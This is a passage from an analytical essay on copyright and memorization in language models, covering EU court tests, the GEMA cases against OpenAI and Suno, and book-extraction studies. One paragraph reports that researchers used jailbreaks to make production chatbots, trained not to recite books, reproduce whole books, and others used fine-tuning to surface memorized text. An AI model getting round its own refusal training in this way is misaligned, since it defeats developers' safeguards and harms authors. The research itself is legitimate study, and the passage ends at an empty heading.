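Several text-similarity scores that researchers use are closer to the design test, because they measure similarity across a whole output. If a chatbot wrote a 600-word essay that included one striking sentence from a novel, ROUGE-L would be low. Two routine weather reports could score much higher even if neither reporter had copied the other. Matching individual passages is closer to what a European judge has to do, provided that somebody then reads the matched passages.

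The Court also refused to make protection depend on how original the work is. The law firm De Bandt explains that this is because, once a work is original, its protection cannot be weaker than that of any other copyright work. A modest table gets the same protection as a famous one, although it may contain fewer creative elements to copy.

The European tests make it hard to turn distinctiveness into a legal score. A formula might give an inventive sentence a weight of 0.9 and a mildly original one a weight of 0.3, and then treat copying the first as three times as serious. To decide infringement, a European court would ask only whether each sentence contained the author's creative choices and whether those choices were recognisable in the output. Such a formula could still help an expert find passages worth showing to the judge. The weights might also help in assessing damage to the author,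 which is a separate question from infringement.

Commentators were unhappy with the new recognisability requirement, which came from Advocate General Maciej Szpunar. An advocate general is an independent adviser who proposes a solution before the judges decide, and Szpunar had also advised the Court in *Pelham*. Wolters Kluwer's *AG Szpunar’s opinion in Mio/konektra* describes how he extended the rule for sound recordings to original works. Wolters Kluwer's *Author’s own personality reflected in works of applied art* objects that the two kinds of right have different purposes, since rights in sound recordings reward investment and copyright in original works rewards creativity. It also objects that the Court dealt with the matter in a single paragraph.

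The more practical complaint is that the judges never said who must recognise the work. Rosati (2025), in *CJEU broadly follows AG and recognizability approach in Mio/konektra judgment*, points out that an interior designer, a member of the public and an AI model trained on hundreds of thousands of furniture designs would give different answers. She expects "endless chaos". That may be too gloomy, since judges in other fields often manage well enough by imagining an ordinary consumer or a skilled professional, but someone still has to choose the observer. A poetry scholar might identify a poet from half a line that most readers would pass over, so the results of an experiment on recognisability would depend heavily on whom the researchers recruited.

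### Dolphins in Lake Balaton

In July 2023 a Hungarian news site reported that a singer called Kozsó wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton. Someone later asked Google's chatbot, Gemini, for a summary of the article. Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, recounts that the answer described a pool 25 metres long, 15 metres wide and 5 metres deep, and mentioned critics who feared for the dolphins and the environment, though the article contained neither the pool nor the critics.

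The site's owner, Like Company, sued Google in Budapest, and the Hungarian court referred four questions to the EU Court of Justice. Like Company relied on a right that the EU created in 2019 for press publishers, which covers the use of their publications by online services, rather than on copyright in its articles. Verfassungsblog (2025) notes that online services may still freely use individual words and "very short extracts". In a Google-funded study, *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market*, Bonadio and Guadamuz (2026) argued that this freedom extends to paraphrased summaries that stay within very short extracts.

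Gemini can look up web pages while answering, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation, so it may copy from an article it has just fetched without having memorized it. At the hearing, one judge asked Google's lawyers whether they accepted that there was a risk of textual memorization. According to Hong, they replied that nobody could rule it out completely, but that there was no evidence of the model reproducing specific articles. A test on the output alone cannot distinguish retrieval from memorization. The distinction may matter little to a publisher who is losing readers, but it mattered a great deal in GEMA v OpenAI, a German case about song lyrics stored in a model.

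Szpunar delivered his opinion in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited* on 3 November 2026. According to Szpunar (2026), publishers complain that chatbots take their articles without paying and then give readers summaries that may replace the originals. He advised the Court not to answer the two questions about training, which he considered hypothetical in this case. He added that EU law generally permits training under its exception for text and data mining.

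He proposed that a provider can infringe the publisher's right through the chatbot's answers in either of two ways. The first depends on access, for example if the chatbot gets around a paywall or an effective block on scraping. The second depends on the answer itself. According to the Court of Justice's Spanish press release, *Comunicado de prensa n.º 155/26* (2026), the answer must reuse the article's form of expression recognisably, and so extensively that the user no longer needs to read the original. Anyone may use the facts, however much the publisher spent on discovering them, because the right does not create a monopoly on the news.

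Rijo reports that paraphrase is not an automatic defence. A chatbot could presumably change every sentence and still follow an article's way of telling the story closely enough to infringe. An exact-match test would not detect this. A chatbot could also quote one brilliant sentence word for word and leave the reader with every reason to open the article. That sentence might be enough for copyright infringement under the *Mio* test, but probably not for infringement of the press right under Szpunar's test, because he adds a requirement about replacing the original. The amount taken matters here, much as it did for copies of Kraftwerk's record.

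Szpunar thought Like Company's own example probably failed. The most specific details in Gemini's answer were the measurements of the pool, which Gemini had made up. A program that scored the answer for unusual content without first comparing it with the article would pick out these numbers. A reader who believed the answer might still have skipped the article, but the publisher would then have lost a visit without Gemini copying its expression.

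It is also hard to establish when a reader no longer needs an article. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, counted 34 points in the opinion that make a claim about the market, 18 of them without a source. The only measurement of traffic, prices or substitution he found there was a marketing site's statistic on searches that end without a click, which Google disputes. This does not make the proposed test a bad one, but a national judge applying it would need better evidence, perhaps from showing people the chatbot's answer and counting how many still open the article.

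The opinion does not bind the judges. They began deliberating after he delivered it and had not yet ruled when Schrepel wrote on 16 November.

### A limit of 160 characters

These tests require somebody to read both texts, which is impossible for a website that receives millions of uploads a day. Since 2021, large platforms in Germany on which users share content have had to prevent some infringing uploads, and most use automatic filters. To stop the filters from blocking too much, German law treats certain uses as minor, including up to 15 seconds of film or sound and up to 160 characters of text, the length of a single text message.

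The 160-character allowance applies only if the use is non-commercial or brings in insignificant income, and the upload contains less than half of the original work and combines it with other material. The law then presumes that the use is permitted, and the platform has to leave the upload online until it has dealt with any complaint. The copyright owner can still complain and win. The allowance therefore limits what a filter may do before a person has looked at the upload, but a court can later find that a shorter extract infringed copyright or that a longer one did not.

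Mueller, Görge and colleagues borrowed the 160-character figure as the threshold for potential infringement in a benchmark in *LLMs and Memorization* (2024). They tested chat models as an ordinary user might use them, and found reproduced text with a fuzzy matching program, which tolerates small differences. They also sensibly compared copyrighted texts with texts in the public domain, because a model that refuses to quote anything will have a very low count but will also refuse to quote texts that anyone may copy. When a model did not produce the protected text, they recorded what it did instead, such as refusing or making something up.

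The models differed greatly. Alpaca, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Luminous performed best overall, while OpenGPT-X, Alpaca and Luminous produced especially few potential infringements in absolute terms. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were not in the second group, so they presumably did well overall because they withheld protected text more often than free text. Developers have long since replaced all these models, so the results are now of historical interest.

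Whether the German threshold of 160 characters is stricter than the usual fifty tokens depends on the text. In the data that Carlini and colleagues used, fifty tokens averaged 127 characters, so the German threshold would require a longer match. At Cooper's figure of about 37 words, fifty tokens would come to roughly 220 characters, and the German threshold would catch shorter passages. Both thresholds are long compared with the extracts in the court cases. The TDC extract has 85 characters in English. Hamlet's line has 41, and Gerald Ford's remark about the monkey, one of the quotations that led *The Nation* to lose *Harper & Row*, has 50.

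A benchmark with this cut-off would miss all three. Missing the TDC extract probably does no harm, but the benchmark would also miss a short creative line from a living author or a complete haiku. The German statute would not treat a whole haiku as a minor use, since it is more than half of the work, but a benchmark that adopts only the statute's character limit loses that condition. The benchmark would also ignore ten extracts of 85 characters each, although together they make 850 characters and might be just the sort of reconstruction that worried the judges in *Infopaq*.

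The 160-character cut-off also catches text that no author could complain about. The garbled wedding advertisement that Lee and colleagues found easily exceeds it, and so would a long passage from the King James Bible quoted in a modern novel. If the benchmark listed the novel as copyrighted, a match with that passage would count against the model, even though the novelist did not write it and anyone may copy it outside Britain, where the Crown still controls printing of that translation.

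Still, a fixed length is useful for a filter or a large benchmark because two testers with the same texts and matching program will get the same result, whereas their judgments of recognisability might differ. A benchmark could keep the 160-character count for comparing models and also measure the share of the work that the model reproduced and the total length of all the extracts from it, as the German statute and *Infopaq* suggest. Both measures would still miss a short, recognisable line from a long play, such as Hamlet's.

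## Nine song lyrics in ChatGPT: GEMA v OpenAI

GEMA, which manages rights for German songwriters and music publishers, sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine German pop songs. The Munich regional court (LG München I) had to decide whether the songs were still recognisable in ChatGPT's answers. On 11 November 2025, three weeks before the Court of Justice's furniture ruling, it held in *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025) that OpenAI's models contained the lyrics and that ChatGPT's answers infringed copyright in them.

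### The songs and the prompts

The lyrics were "Atemlos" by Kristina Bach, "Männer" ("Men") and "Bochum" by Herbert Grönemeyer, "Über den Wolken" ("Above the Clouds") by Reinhard Mey, "36 Grad", "Junge", and three songs by Rolf Zuckowski. OpenAI agreed that all nine were in the training data of the two models at issue, 4 and 4o.

GEMA's lawyers asked ChatGPT questions such as "What are the lyrics of [title]?" and "What is the chorus of [title]?", then asked for the first and second verses. Some of the chats used custom versions of ChatGPT with web search switched off. GEMA's instructions described these versions as experts who knew all song lyrics and could reproduce them correctly. ChatGPT did not search the web for any of the answers, so the lyrics must have come from the model.

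### How the judges found the lyrics in the models

The judges compared the training texts with the outputs. They reasoned that a model has memorized a text if a simple question produces a long enough match with the training data. They noted that when the training data is unknown, researchers can instead measure the model's confidence in its output, which tends to be very high for memorized text.

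The court found, in one sentence, that the lyrics were too long and complex for the models to have reproduced them by chance. It set no minimum length, calculated no probabilities and did not compare the lyrics with songs the models could not have seen.

Most of the outputs were long enough that this hardly matters. The difficult case is "Männer", in which the judges relied on only fifteen consecutive words. Four of those were "Männer" itself, which was in the question as the song's title. At a generous estimate, a model that had never seen the song could guess each of the other eleven words correctly one time in five. It would then get all eleven right about once in 49 million attempts (0.2¹¹), so chance is still a very poor explanation.

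Fifteen words are far fewer than the usual threshold of fifty tokens, but researchers chose that threshold for a different task. Nasr and colleagues looked for matches anywhere in an enormous collection of text, where there are many chances for a coincidental match. GEMA asked for one named song and compared the answer with that song.

The fifteen words do not show how much of "Männer" the models had stored. GEMA claimed that the models had stored every lyric in full, and that ChatGPT made mistakes only because it picks words partly at random. The judges also wrote that the models had absorbed the lyrics completely. But ChatGPT had added invented text to the correct lines of "Männer", so the models may have stored only the opening, perhaps because websites quote it more often than the rest. The probabilities the models assigned to the missing lines might have settled this. Developers can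 request word probabilities through OpenAI's programming interface, but the judges did not rely on any.

### Thirteen questions

OpenAI objected that GEMA had provoked the outputs by testing its prompts repeatedly and by telling the custom chatbots that they were experts. To show how a user can provoke an output, OpenAI submitted a riddle in which the model had to answer thirteen questions with one word each and join the answers into a sentence. The questions asked for, among other things, another word for "without breath", 6 times 6 as a number, and the surname of Manuel, Germany's goalkeeper at the 2014 World Cup (Neuer, which also means "new" in German).

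The answers formed a sentence that means roughly "breathless through the night 36 degrees until a new day wakes no fan". Nine of its thirteen German words come from the chorus of "Atemlos" and four from the chorus of "36 Grad". The output is not evidence of memorization, because OpenAI had put the lyrics into the questions. Someone who had never heard either song could solve the riddle, and so could a model trained without them.

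The judges agreed that users can provoke outputs but thought the riddle supported GEMA, whose prompts were nothing like it. GEMA's prompts gave the model a song's title and no other part of the lyric. Prompts can also leak text in extraction experiments, when a tester gives the model a passage from the book it is supposed to recall. Testers can check a suspicious prompt by trying it on a model that was not trained on the work.

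The judges did not discuss the instruction to act as an expert. It contained no lyrics, so it cannot explain the correct lines, though it may have made the chatbot more likely to invent a verse it could not reproduce. The judges also did not say how many attempts had failed, but a few hundred attempts would hardly improve odds of one in 49 million, so repeated testing is also a weak objection. GEMA submitted further outputs for all nine songs, some from requests for guitar chords.

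### Whether memorization is copying

OpenAI's more fundamental objection was that a model does not copy a text by memorizing it. It argued that the weights reflect patterns learned from all the training data, and that nobody can identify which part holds a particular song. In OpenAI's view, a sequence of words gets a probability only when the model processes a prompt, and researchers who call a text memorized mean only that the model can generate it.

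The judges decided that they did not need to know how memorization works. European law covers reproduction by any means and in any form, including copies that people can perceive only with a device. The judges compared the models to MP3 files, which discard sounds that people cannot hear, and to a type of JPEG file that scatters a picture's information. It was enough for them that a user could bring up the lyrics on a screen by asking a chatbot a simple question.

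The MP3 comparison is only partly convincing. A listener adds nothing to an MP3 file by pressing play, but a chatbot user has to write a prompt, which may contain none of the text or all of it. If a model were a copy of every text it could produce, OpenAI's riddle would make every competent model a copy of "Atemlos". The comparison holds for GEMA's prompts because they contained so little of the lyrics. A model that writes out a chorus after seeing only the title must already have had the rest in its weights.

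OpenAI also relied on the exception for text and data mining. The judges accepted that the exception can cover copies a developer makes while assembling training data. They held that it does not cover copies that remain in the finished model, because those are not used for further analysis.

### Recognising a song among invented lines

OpenAI pointed out that nearly all the outputs contained errors, and argued that these outputs were hallucinations, meaning text the model had made up. The judges replied that an altered version can also infringe copyright. They asked whether at least one original element of each lyric was recognisable in the output, and cited Szpunar's opinion in the furniture case, which the Court of Justice had not yet decided.

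For five of the songs, including "Atemlos" and "Bochum", ChatGPT had reproduced so much that the judges had no doubts. They examined the other four individually and found that in each, the correctly reproduced passage was original enough to count as a work by itself and was still recognisable despite the invented text around it.

| Song | Passage reproduced | Words | Words already in the title | Characters |
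|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Männer" | four lines of the first verse | 15 | 4 | about 110 |
| "36 Grad" | chorus | 25 | 4 | about 130 |
| "Es schneit" | chorus | 34 | 8 | about 190 |
| "Über den Wolken" | first verse and chorus | 74 | 3 | about 440 |

A benchmark with the 160-character threshold would have missed the first two. Cooper estimates that fifty tokens are about 37 words. By that estimate, only "Über den Wolken" would clearly pass the usual memorization test, though "Es schneit" might also pass because German words often split into more tokens than English ones.

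ChatGPT repeated the chorus of "Es schneit" three times and spelled its last word differently each time, as "gehn", "gehen" and "geh'n". It also changed the punctuation. An exact-match program could treat these differences as errors, but a listener would still hear the same song.

The judges in effect ignored the invented words and looked for an original passage of the lyrics that remained, rather than scoring the whole answer. This is sensible if the question is whether the chatbot copied anything, because otherwise a developer could escape liability by making the chatbot's answers longer.

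For "36 Grad", ChatGPT gave the chorus correctly and then invented the first verse when the lawyers asked for it. OpenAI wanted the judges to assess each answer separately, but the judges treated both answers as one output. This made little difference, since the chorus would have been even easier to recognise on its own.

### Fifteen words of "Männer"

The judges found that fifteen words of "Männer" were enough to infringe copyright, and they based this decision on what the words expressed. They mentioned the number while describing the passage but did not set a fifteen-word rule, although people sometimes summarise the ruling as if they had.

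Each of the four lines begins with "Männer" and states something that men do or need, such as crying in secret. The judges noted the repeated opening, the parallel structure and the deliberately plain language. They found originality in the contrast between outward strength and inner fragility, and thought the lines went against stereotypes about men.

Much of this would score low on surprisal. Once a reader has seen two lines that start with "Männer", a third is easy to predict, but the judges counted the repetition as one of the writer's creative choices.

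A reader looking for contrast and rhythm could probably find them in most pop choruses, so the court's standard for originality seems low. That standard is consistent with *Infopaq*, under which parts of sentences might qualify as original.

### Who made the copy, and who gets the blame for the rest

OpenAI argued that the user produces the output by writing the prompt. The judges held OpenAI responsible because it had trained and operated the models and GEMA's simple questions had not dictated any content. They added that responsibility could shift to a user who provokes an output. Whoever submitted the thirteen-question riddle would therefore have a weak claim against OpenAI.

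GEMA lost on one point, its claim that ChatGPT violated the songwriters' personality rights by presenting altered lyrics as their work. The judges found that the false attributions affected the writers only in their professional lives and were not serious enough, and that for "36 Grad" and "Junge" ChatGPT had named the bands instead of the writers. A songwriter may still dislike being credited with a bad verse that ChatGPT made up, but no measure of memorization would detect that harm, because the verse matches nothing in the training data.

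### The same argument applied to tunes

The same court decided a second GEMA case on 31 July 2026, against Suno, whose program generates songs from written instructions. The case concerned "Atemlos durch die Nacht", "Daddy Cool", "Rasputin", "Big in Japan", "Forever Young" and the chorus of "Mambo No. 5". LG München I (2026) again held that the models contained the works and that the outputs infringed copyright. The order also covers copies that Suno made in the United States for training.

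This time GEMA's staff and lawyers had typed in each song's complete lyrics, along with its title and a musical style. The result would have been worthless as evidence that a model had memorized the words, for the same reason as OpenAI's riddle. But GEMA was suing over the music, and the prompts did not describe the tune.

Suno replied that the syllables and stresses of lyrics dictate a song's rhythm and melodic outline. The judges accepted that words can influence where the stresses fall and how long some notes last, but pointed out that a composer can set the same words to entirely different notes and chords, as a slow ballad or a fast dance track. This seems right, though it means that matching pitches and chords are better evidence of memorization than matching rhythm. The judges also cited experiments by Roh and colleagues, who replaced the lyrics with similar-sounding nonsense and found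 that Suno's model still produced music very close to the originals.

Suno also complained about the number of attempts. GEMA had entered 3,779 prompts, of which 338 concerned these six works. It had used the same prompt 176 times for "Atemlos durch die Nacht" and 124 times for "Big in Japan", but only four times for "Mambo No. 5". GEMA said that the other attempts had also produced infringing songs, and that it had chosen the clearest example for each work.

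The judges answered, correctly, that repeating a prompt does not steer the model, because the probabilities stay the same each time. But the program makes two recordings per prompt, so GEMA had 352 versions of "Atemlos" to choose from, and the closest of 352 will resemble the original more than a typical one does. A long match in melody and harmony is still unlikely to be chance, and Suno did not argue that it was. The selection matters more for estimating harm, because a tune that appears in one of 352 recordings threatens the songwriter much less than one that appears in all of them.

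Suno argued that its model was too small to store even 1% of its training data. The judges considered this irrelevant, because GEMA had to prove only that the model contained six particular works. Under their clarified definition, a model can memorize a work without storing it completely or exactly, provided that it has absorbed some of the content as well as general patterns. This definition fits the evidence about "Männer" better than the earlier statement that OpenAI's models had absorbed the lyrics completely.

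Looking for an exact match would make little sense for music, because music models discard fine detail during training. The judges noted that researchers instead combine automatic scores for melody, rhythm and harmony with human listeners' opinions.

The chorus of "Mambo No. 5" was the least elaborate of the works. It combines a riff from Pérez Prado's original, which the judges considered generic, with a new vocal line built from one two-bar motif and two variations. The judges found creativity in the insistent repetition, much as they had in "Männer", and even Suno's expert saw a small degree of creativity in the tune.

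### The appeals

The two sides described the OpenAI judgment differently. GEMA announced in *Europe's first landmark ruling on AI* that OpenAI should have acquired rights to the lyrics for training and operating ChatGPT. OpenAI told JUVE Patent that the decision concerned "a limited set of lyrics" and did not affect the millions of people in Germany who use its technology. OpenAI is right that the ruling covers only nine lyrics, and GEMA's summary is somewhat broader than the judgment, because the copies OpenAI made while assembling its training data were not part of the dispute. But the judges also wrote that the data-mining exception does not cover training on protected works if developers cannot prevent memorization, which would affect far more than nine songs.

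OpenAI appealed to the Higher Regional Court in Munich (case 6 U 3662/25 e). Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the case as pending, and the music site laut.de reported in *KI-Urteil* (2026) that the appeal was still under way on 31 July 2026. The Suno judgment was not final either. Until the appeal court decides, GEMA can enforce each ban against OpenAI if it provides €200,000 in security.

The first judges saw no need to consult the EU Court of Justice. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, they expected the Court to clarify the law in the Hungarian case against Google. Szpunar has since advised the Court not to answer that case's questions about training. The appeal judges in Munich may therefore have to decide without the Court's guidance or refer questions of their own.

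## Whole books and five-word matches: the dispute over how long a match must be

The Munich judges could rely on fifteen words of "Männer" because GEMA's lawyers had asked ChatGPT for one short song by name. A researcher who tests a whole novel gets thousands of matches, most of them very short, and has to decide which ones show that the model memorized the book. One group of researchers counts a match only if it reaches the usual fifty tokens. Another counts matches of five words, and reported in 2026 that commercial models could reproduce up to 90% of some books. Cooper, from the first group, argued in a September 2026 note that this measurement was invalid. People preparing copyright lawsuits wanted to cite the second group's paper and had been asking him about it.

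### How many tries a passage takes

The usual test looks only at a model's most probable continuation, so a passage either passes or fails. Most people use models with some randomness, so it is more useful to know how often the passage would appear. In their study of books, Cooper and colleagues calculate this directly by multiplying the probabilities the model gives to the tokens of the true suffix. The product is the extraction probability, the share of tries in which the model would produce exactly that suffix when given the prefix.

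Suppose a suffix has fifty tokens. The model gives 47 of them a probability of 99% each and the other three, perhaps an odd name and two surprising adjectives, only 40% each. The extraction probability is 0.99⁴⁷ × 0.4³, or about 4%, so the first success takes an average of 1/0.04 = 25 tries. The chance of seeing the suffix at least once in 25 tries is 1 − 0.96²⁵, or about 64%, and it takes about 74 tries to reach 95%.

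The three uncertain tokens cause nearly all the difficulty, since without them the passage would appear on more than half of all tries. They could also make the usual test fail. If the model gave another adjective a 50% probability, greedy decoding would always choose it, and the tester would record no memorization of a passage that ordinary users would get once in every 25 tries.

Cooper and colleagues count a passage as extracted if the model has at least a 0.1% chance of producing it, or one success in a thousand tries. Over fifty tokens, this requires an average probability of about 87% per token, which a model hardly ever reaches on text it has not memorized. Some passages are far above the threshold. One of the first Llama models had a 35% chance of producing a quotation from *The Great Gatsby*, so a user would need about three tries to get it. The researchers say that 0.1% is a threshold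 for scientific evidence and that a court might reasonably want a higher one, because few people will send the same prompt a thousand times.

### Sliding a window across a novel

Cooper and colleagues applied this calculation to 200 books and 14 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection that several developers are known to have used for training.

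The researchers took the first 100 tokens of a book, used the first 50 as the prefix and the next 50 as the suffix, and calculated the extraction probability. They then moved forward ten characters, about two words, and repeated this to the end of the book. *The Great Gatsby* has about 27,000 overlapping windows. The overlap is useful because outsiders rarely know where a developer split the text for training, and a passage can be easy to extract from one starting point and hard to extract from another nearby. For each character of the text, the researchers kept the highest probability of any suffix that included it, and they drew the results as a coloured strip that shows where in the book the memorized passages are.

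Most of the models had not memorized most of the books, even in part. But Llama 3.1 70B had memorized *1984* and *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* almost entirely. When the researchers gave it the first few words of *Harry Potter*, it produced a nearly perfect copy of the whole book, which has more than 300 pages. Neither coincidence nor a prompt that gave away the text could explain this.

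Given these results, developers can't truthfully tell a court that their models contain only general statistics about language. But authors can't assume that a model has stored their books just because it has stored *Harry Potter*. Because memorization varies so much from book to book, it is also harder for a few authors to sue on behalf of all the others. The experts in *Kadrey*, who could not get more than fifty words of the plaintiffs' books out of Llama, may have been testing books that it had not memorized well.

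The study covers only models that continue a text, not chatbots. In *Extracting Books from Production Language Models* (January 2026), Ahmed, Cooper and others later tested commercial systems that developers have trained not to recite books. They used jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around such training. Cooper describes the results as similar to those of the *Harry Potter* experiment, in that a short opening prompt could lead to a whole book.

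Requiring an exact match also misses a lot of copying. *Estimating Near-Verbatim Extraction Risk in Language Models* (2026), by several of the same researchers, covers passages reproduced with small differences. In that paper, many passages with only about a 0.1% chance of exact reproduction could be extracted almost word for word on a single try, without any randomness. In the example with three uncertain tokens, a model that chose a different token at all three points but otherwise followed the original would still get 47 of the 50 tokens right. A thousand tries may therefore greatly overestimate the effort needed to get a recognisable copy.

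### Novels from plot summaries

In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to turn plot summaries into full prose, as a commercial writing assistant might well do. They did not give the models any of the original wording as a prefix. In some experiments they trained a model on an author's other books and tested it on one they had held back. In others they trained it only on Haruki Murakami's novels and tested it on 51 books by 32 other writers.

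For each test, they divided the book into excerpts, usually of 300 to 500 words. GPT-4o summarized each excerpt at about half its length, keeping the sentences in order. They then gave the fine-tuned model each summary 100 times, asking for an excerpt of the original length in the author's style. A book with 300 excerpts produced 30,000 answers, about 100 times the length of the book.

Some of the answers contained very long passages from the real books. DeepSeek reproduced 406 consecutive words of Joan Didion's essay on self-respect. The summary had mentioned a paper bag as a cure for crying, the heroine of *Wuthering Heights* and cold showers. The output also included two details that were not in the summary, that the bag came from Food Fair and that Waterloo was supposedly won on the playing fields of Eton, so the model must have memorized them.

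Cooper accepts that the long passages are genuine, and he thinks fine-tuning could plausibly reveal huge amounts of memorized text that nobody has found yet. Two of his co-authors had already used fine-tuning to extract *New York Times* articles from ChatGPT.

Of GPT-4o's matches longer than 20 words, 40% came from a different excerpt than the one the prompt described, compared with 21% for Gemini and 14% for DeepSeek. A novelist who uses such a tool for help with style could therefore publish somebody else's sentences without asking for them or recognising them.

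Fine-tuning on other authors' books, including Virginia Woolf's public-domain ones, gave results close to fine-tuning on Murakami's. Liu and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning brings out text the models had already memorized. They found 80 of their 81 test books in pirated collections. They also searched two large web datasets for the longest extracted passages, and about 13% of those over 150 words were in neither, even ignoring capitals and punctuation. This suggests that the models learned at least some books from complete copies and not only from quotations online, although the two datasets don't cover the whole web.

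### What 43% of a romance novel means

The 90% figure is a coverage score, the share of a book's words that fall within at least one match. Liu and colleagues compared every answer with the entire book and marked each run of five or more consecutive words that appeared in both. They removed runs of five words that were also in the prompt, then combined the matches from all the answers. Coverage averaged 35% when they fine-tuned on the same author's books and 49% on Murakami's.

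These are some of the results for GPT-4o after training on Murakami:

| Book | Coverage | Longest passage in one answer | Passages over 20 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Coraline* | 92% | 394 words | 249 |
| *The Handmaid's Tale* | 72% | 425 words | 551 |
| *The Love Hypothesis* | 43% | 17 words | 0 |
| *Human Acts* | 25% | 15 words | 0 |
| *Midnight's Children* | 23% | 103 words | 36 |

(According to Cooper, the passage lengths include only matches with the excerpt that the prompt described.)

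*The Love Hypothesis*, a romance by Ali Hazelwood, has almost twice the coverage of Salman Rushdie's *Midnight's Children* but produced no long passages, while Rushdie's novel produced 36. Cooper counted 24 results out of 243 with coverage between 20% and 51% but no passage longer than 20 words. He objects to presenting coverage scores and long passages side by side, because readers will assume that the long passages are typical of the matches behind the scores. He also complains that the paper did not report how many matches were of each length, so readers could not tell how much of any coverage score came from short ones.

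Liu and colleagues also report the longest "block" of each book, which they make by joining matches from different answers. The longest block for *The Hunger Games* has 3,761 words, but the longest passage GPT-4o wrote in one answer had 467.

### Phrases that anyone might write

Cooper first objects that five words are too few. His example is "two cups on the table", which a model could have memorized from a novel or could just as easily have written because people often put cups on tables. If the phrase occurs six times in the book and once in the model's answers, all six occurrences count as covered.

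Liu and colleagues' program counts a contraction such as "don't" as two words, so the four-word phrase "I don't know what" meets the five-word minimum.

Generating each answer a hundred times makes coincidences much more likely. At 400 words per answer, 30,000 answers contain 12 million words. A phrase that comes up by chance once per million words would appear about twelve times, and a single appearance is enough to count as a match. Asking for each excerpt only once would produce far fewer accidental matches, but also fewer genuine ones.

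Liu and colleagues define extraction as reproducing a passage long enough that chance is unlikely, and Cooper points out that a five-word match doesn't meet their definition. He doesn't dismiss short matches entirely. Many of them together could be good evidence if researchers first measured how many to expect from a model that had never seen the book.

### Words supplied by the summary

A summary can also give the model words that the model is supposed to recall from memory. In another of Cooper's invented examples, the summary mentions a hobbit named Frodo and his companion Sam, who decide one night to go down to the marsh. The model writes "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh", and the original has the same eight words. The match looks distinctive because of the names, but the summary supplied them. The program removes nothing, because the summary doesn't contain any five consecutive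 words of the match.

The risk was greater for GPT-4o, because Liu and colleagues also told it to use every sentence of the summary in order and leave out no detail. This instruction is not in their paper, but Cooper found it in the code they published.

Liu and colleagues do not appear to have published a direct reply to Cooper, but they analyze this problem in their September version. On average, the summaries contained 57% of the names in an excerpt and about 20% of its other significant words. The researchers checked whether summaries that revealed more of the excerpt led to longer matches and found almost no relationship, with every correlation below 0.1.

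This is reassuring about the long passages, which Cooper had already accepted. It is less helpful for coverage, because the researchers looked only at the longest match for each excerpt, not the many short ones. All the summaries were also quite detailed. If every summary names the characters and gives the events in order, comparing them will not show what would happen without that help. A better test would repeat the experiment with one-sentence summaries and measure how far coverage falls.

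### A book the model has never seen

A negative control would address both objections. The researchers would take a novel published after the model was trained, write the same kind of summaries, generate a hundred answers as before and calculate coverage. The model could not have memorized the novel, so any coverage would have to come from common phrases or the summaries. Liu and colleagues have run other controls, but not this one.

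In one of them they fine-tuned the models on computer-generated stories instead of real books, then tested them on *The Handmaid's Tale*. GPT-4o's results were as follows:

| GPT-4o | Coverage | Longest passage in one answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 6.3% | 18 words |
| Fine-tuned on synthetic stories | 19.4% | 18 words |
| Fine-tuned on Murakami | 72.3% | 425 words |

Liu and colleagues described the synthetic result as "near-zero extraction". Cooper replies that 19.4% cannot count as practically nothing in a control and almost a fifth of a book in the main results. This seems to me his most damaging point, because it needs no assumption about what the model had memorized. Coverage tripled while the longest passage stayed the same, as one would expect if the model had become better at writing fiction without recalling any more of Margaret Atwood's.

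The control still gives Liu and colleagues some support. Both tests used summaries of the same book, so if the summaries and common phrases explained everything, the synthetic stories should have produced a figure much closer to 72%. Cooper suggests that training on real novels could make a model better at turning a summary into the kind of wording novelists use. That might explain some of the gap, but it cannot explain 551 passages of more than 20 words.

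The September version adds a control for coincidence, which compares the answers generated for one book with the text of an unrelated book. On average these answers covered 11.1% of that book, whereas the text of one real book covered only 0.9% of another. Cooper was therefore right that common phrases matter, but they are too few to explain the highest scores. The control can't measure the effect of the summaries, because they described a different story from the one in the unrelated book.

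Much of *The Handmaid's Tale* and *Coraline* was probably memorized, though the true shares are likely lower than 72% and 92%. Very little of *Human Acts* may have been memorized, since it had 25% coverage and no long passages. *The Love Hypothesis* is harder to judge. Cooper's cost estimates imply that testing GPT-4o on one more book would cost less than $200, so testing it on a single new romance novel could settle much of the argument about *The Love Hypothesis*.

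Liu and colleagues also argue that the three models must have memorized the same material, because their coverage scores rise and fall together from book to book. That is plausible for the long passages, but novels in simple, conversational prose contain more common phrases, so any good model would match more of their text. Even before fine-tuning, GPT-4o's coverage ranged from 3.5% for Ted Chiang's *Stories of Your Life and Others* to 15.3% for Cheryl Strayed's *Wild*.

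### A tropical vine and a stock phrase

The Didion passage includes the five-word phrases "candlelight flickering on the liana" (a liana is a tropical vine) and "who and what we are". A great many people must have written the second phrase, but very few besides Didion can have written the first.

A five-word minimum counts both phrases, and a fifty-token minimum counts neither when they appear on their own. Inside a 406-word match, both methods count them equally. If a model used the vine phrase in an otherwise original essay about dinner parties, a reader who knew Didion might recognise it at once, and under *Infopaq* a European court could ask whether those few words were her own creation. The fifty-token test would miss the phrase, and the coverage score would find it but give it no more weight than the other one. A minimum based on rarity rather than length would at least distinguish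 the two phrases.

A phrase's rarity would not show how much it matters to the essay. Didion's dinner in the rain forest is only an illustration. Her main claim, that to have self-respect is "potentially to have everything", is made in quite ordinary words.

Coverage of a whole book has the same limitation. A model that recites only the last chapter of a detective story will score far lower than one that recites every other chapter, even though the last chapter contains the solution. Cooper and colleagues' coloured strips could help because they show where the memorized passages are. If readers had already marked the most important parts of the book, a researcher could check how many of those parts the model had memorized.

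The best minimum match length also depends on the use. Someone who tells a court that a model has stored a book should prefer a minimum of fifty tokens, since a false accusation is worse than an incomplete one. Someone looking for passages to show a literary expert could start with five-word matches, as long as the expert then discarded most of them.

### Whether the fragments could replace a book

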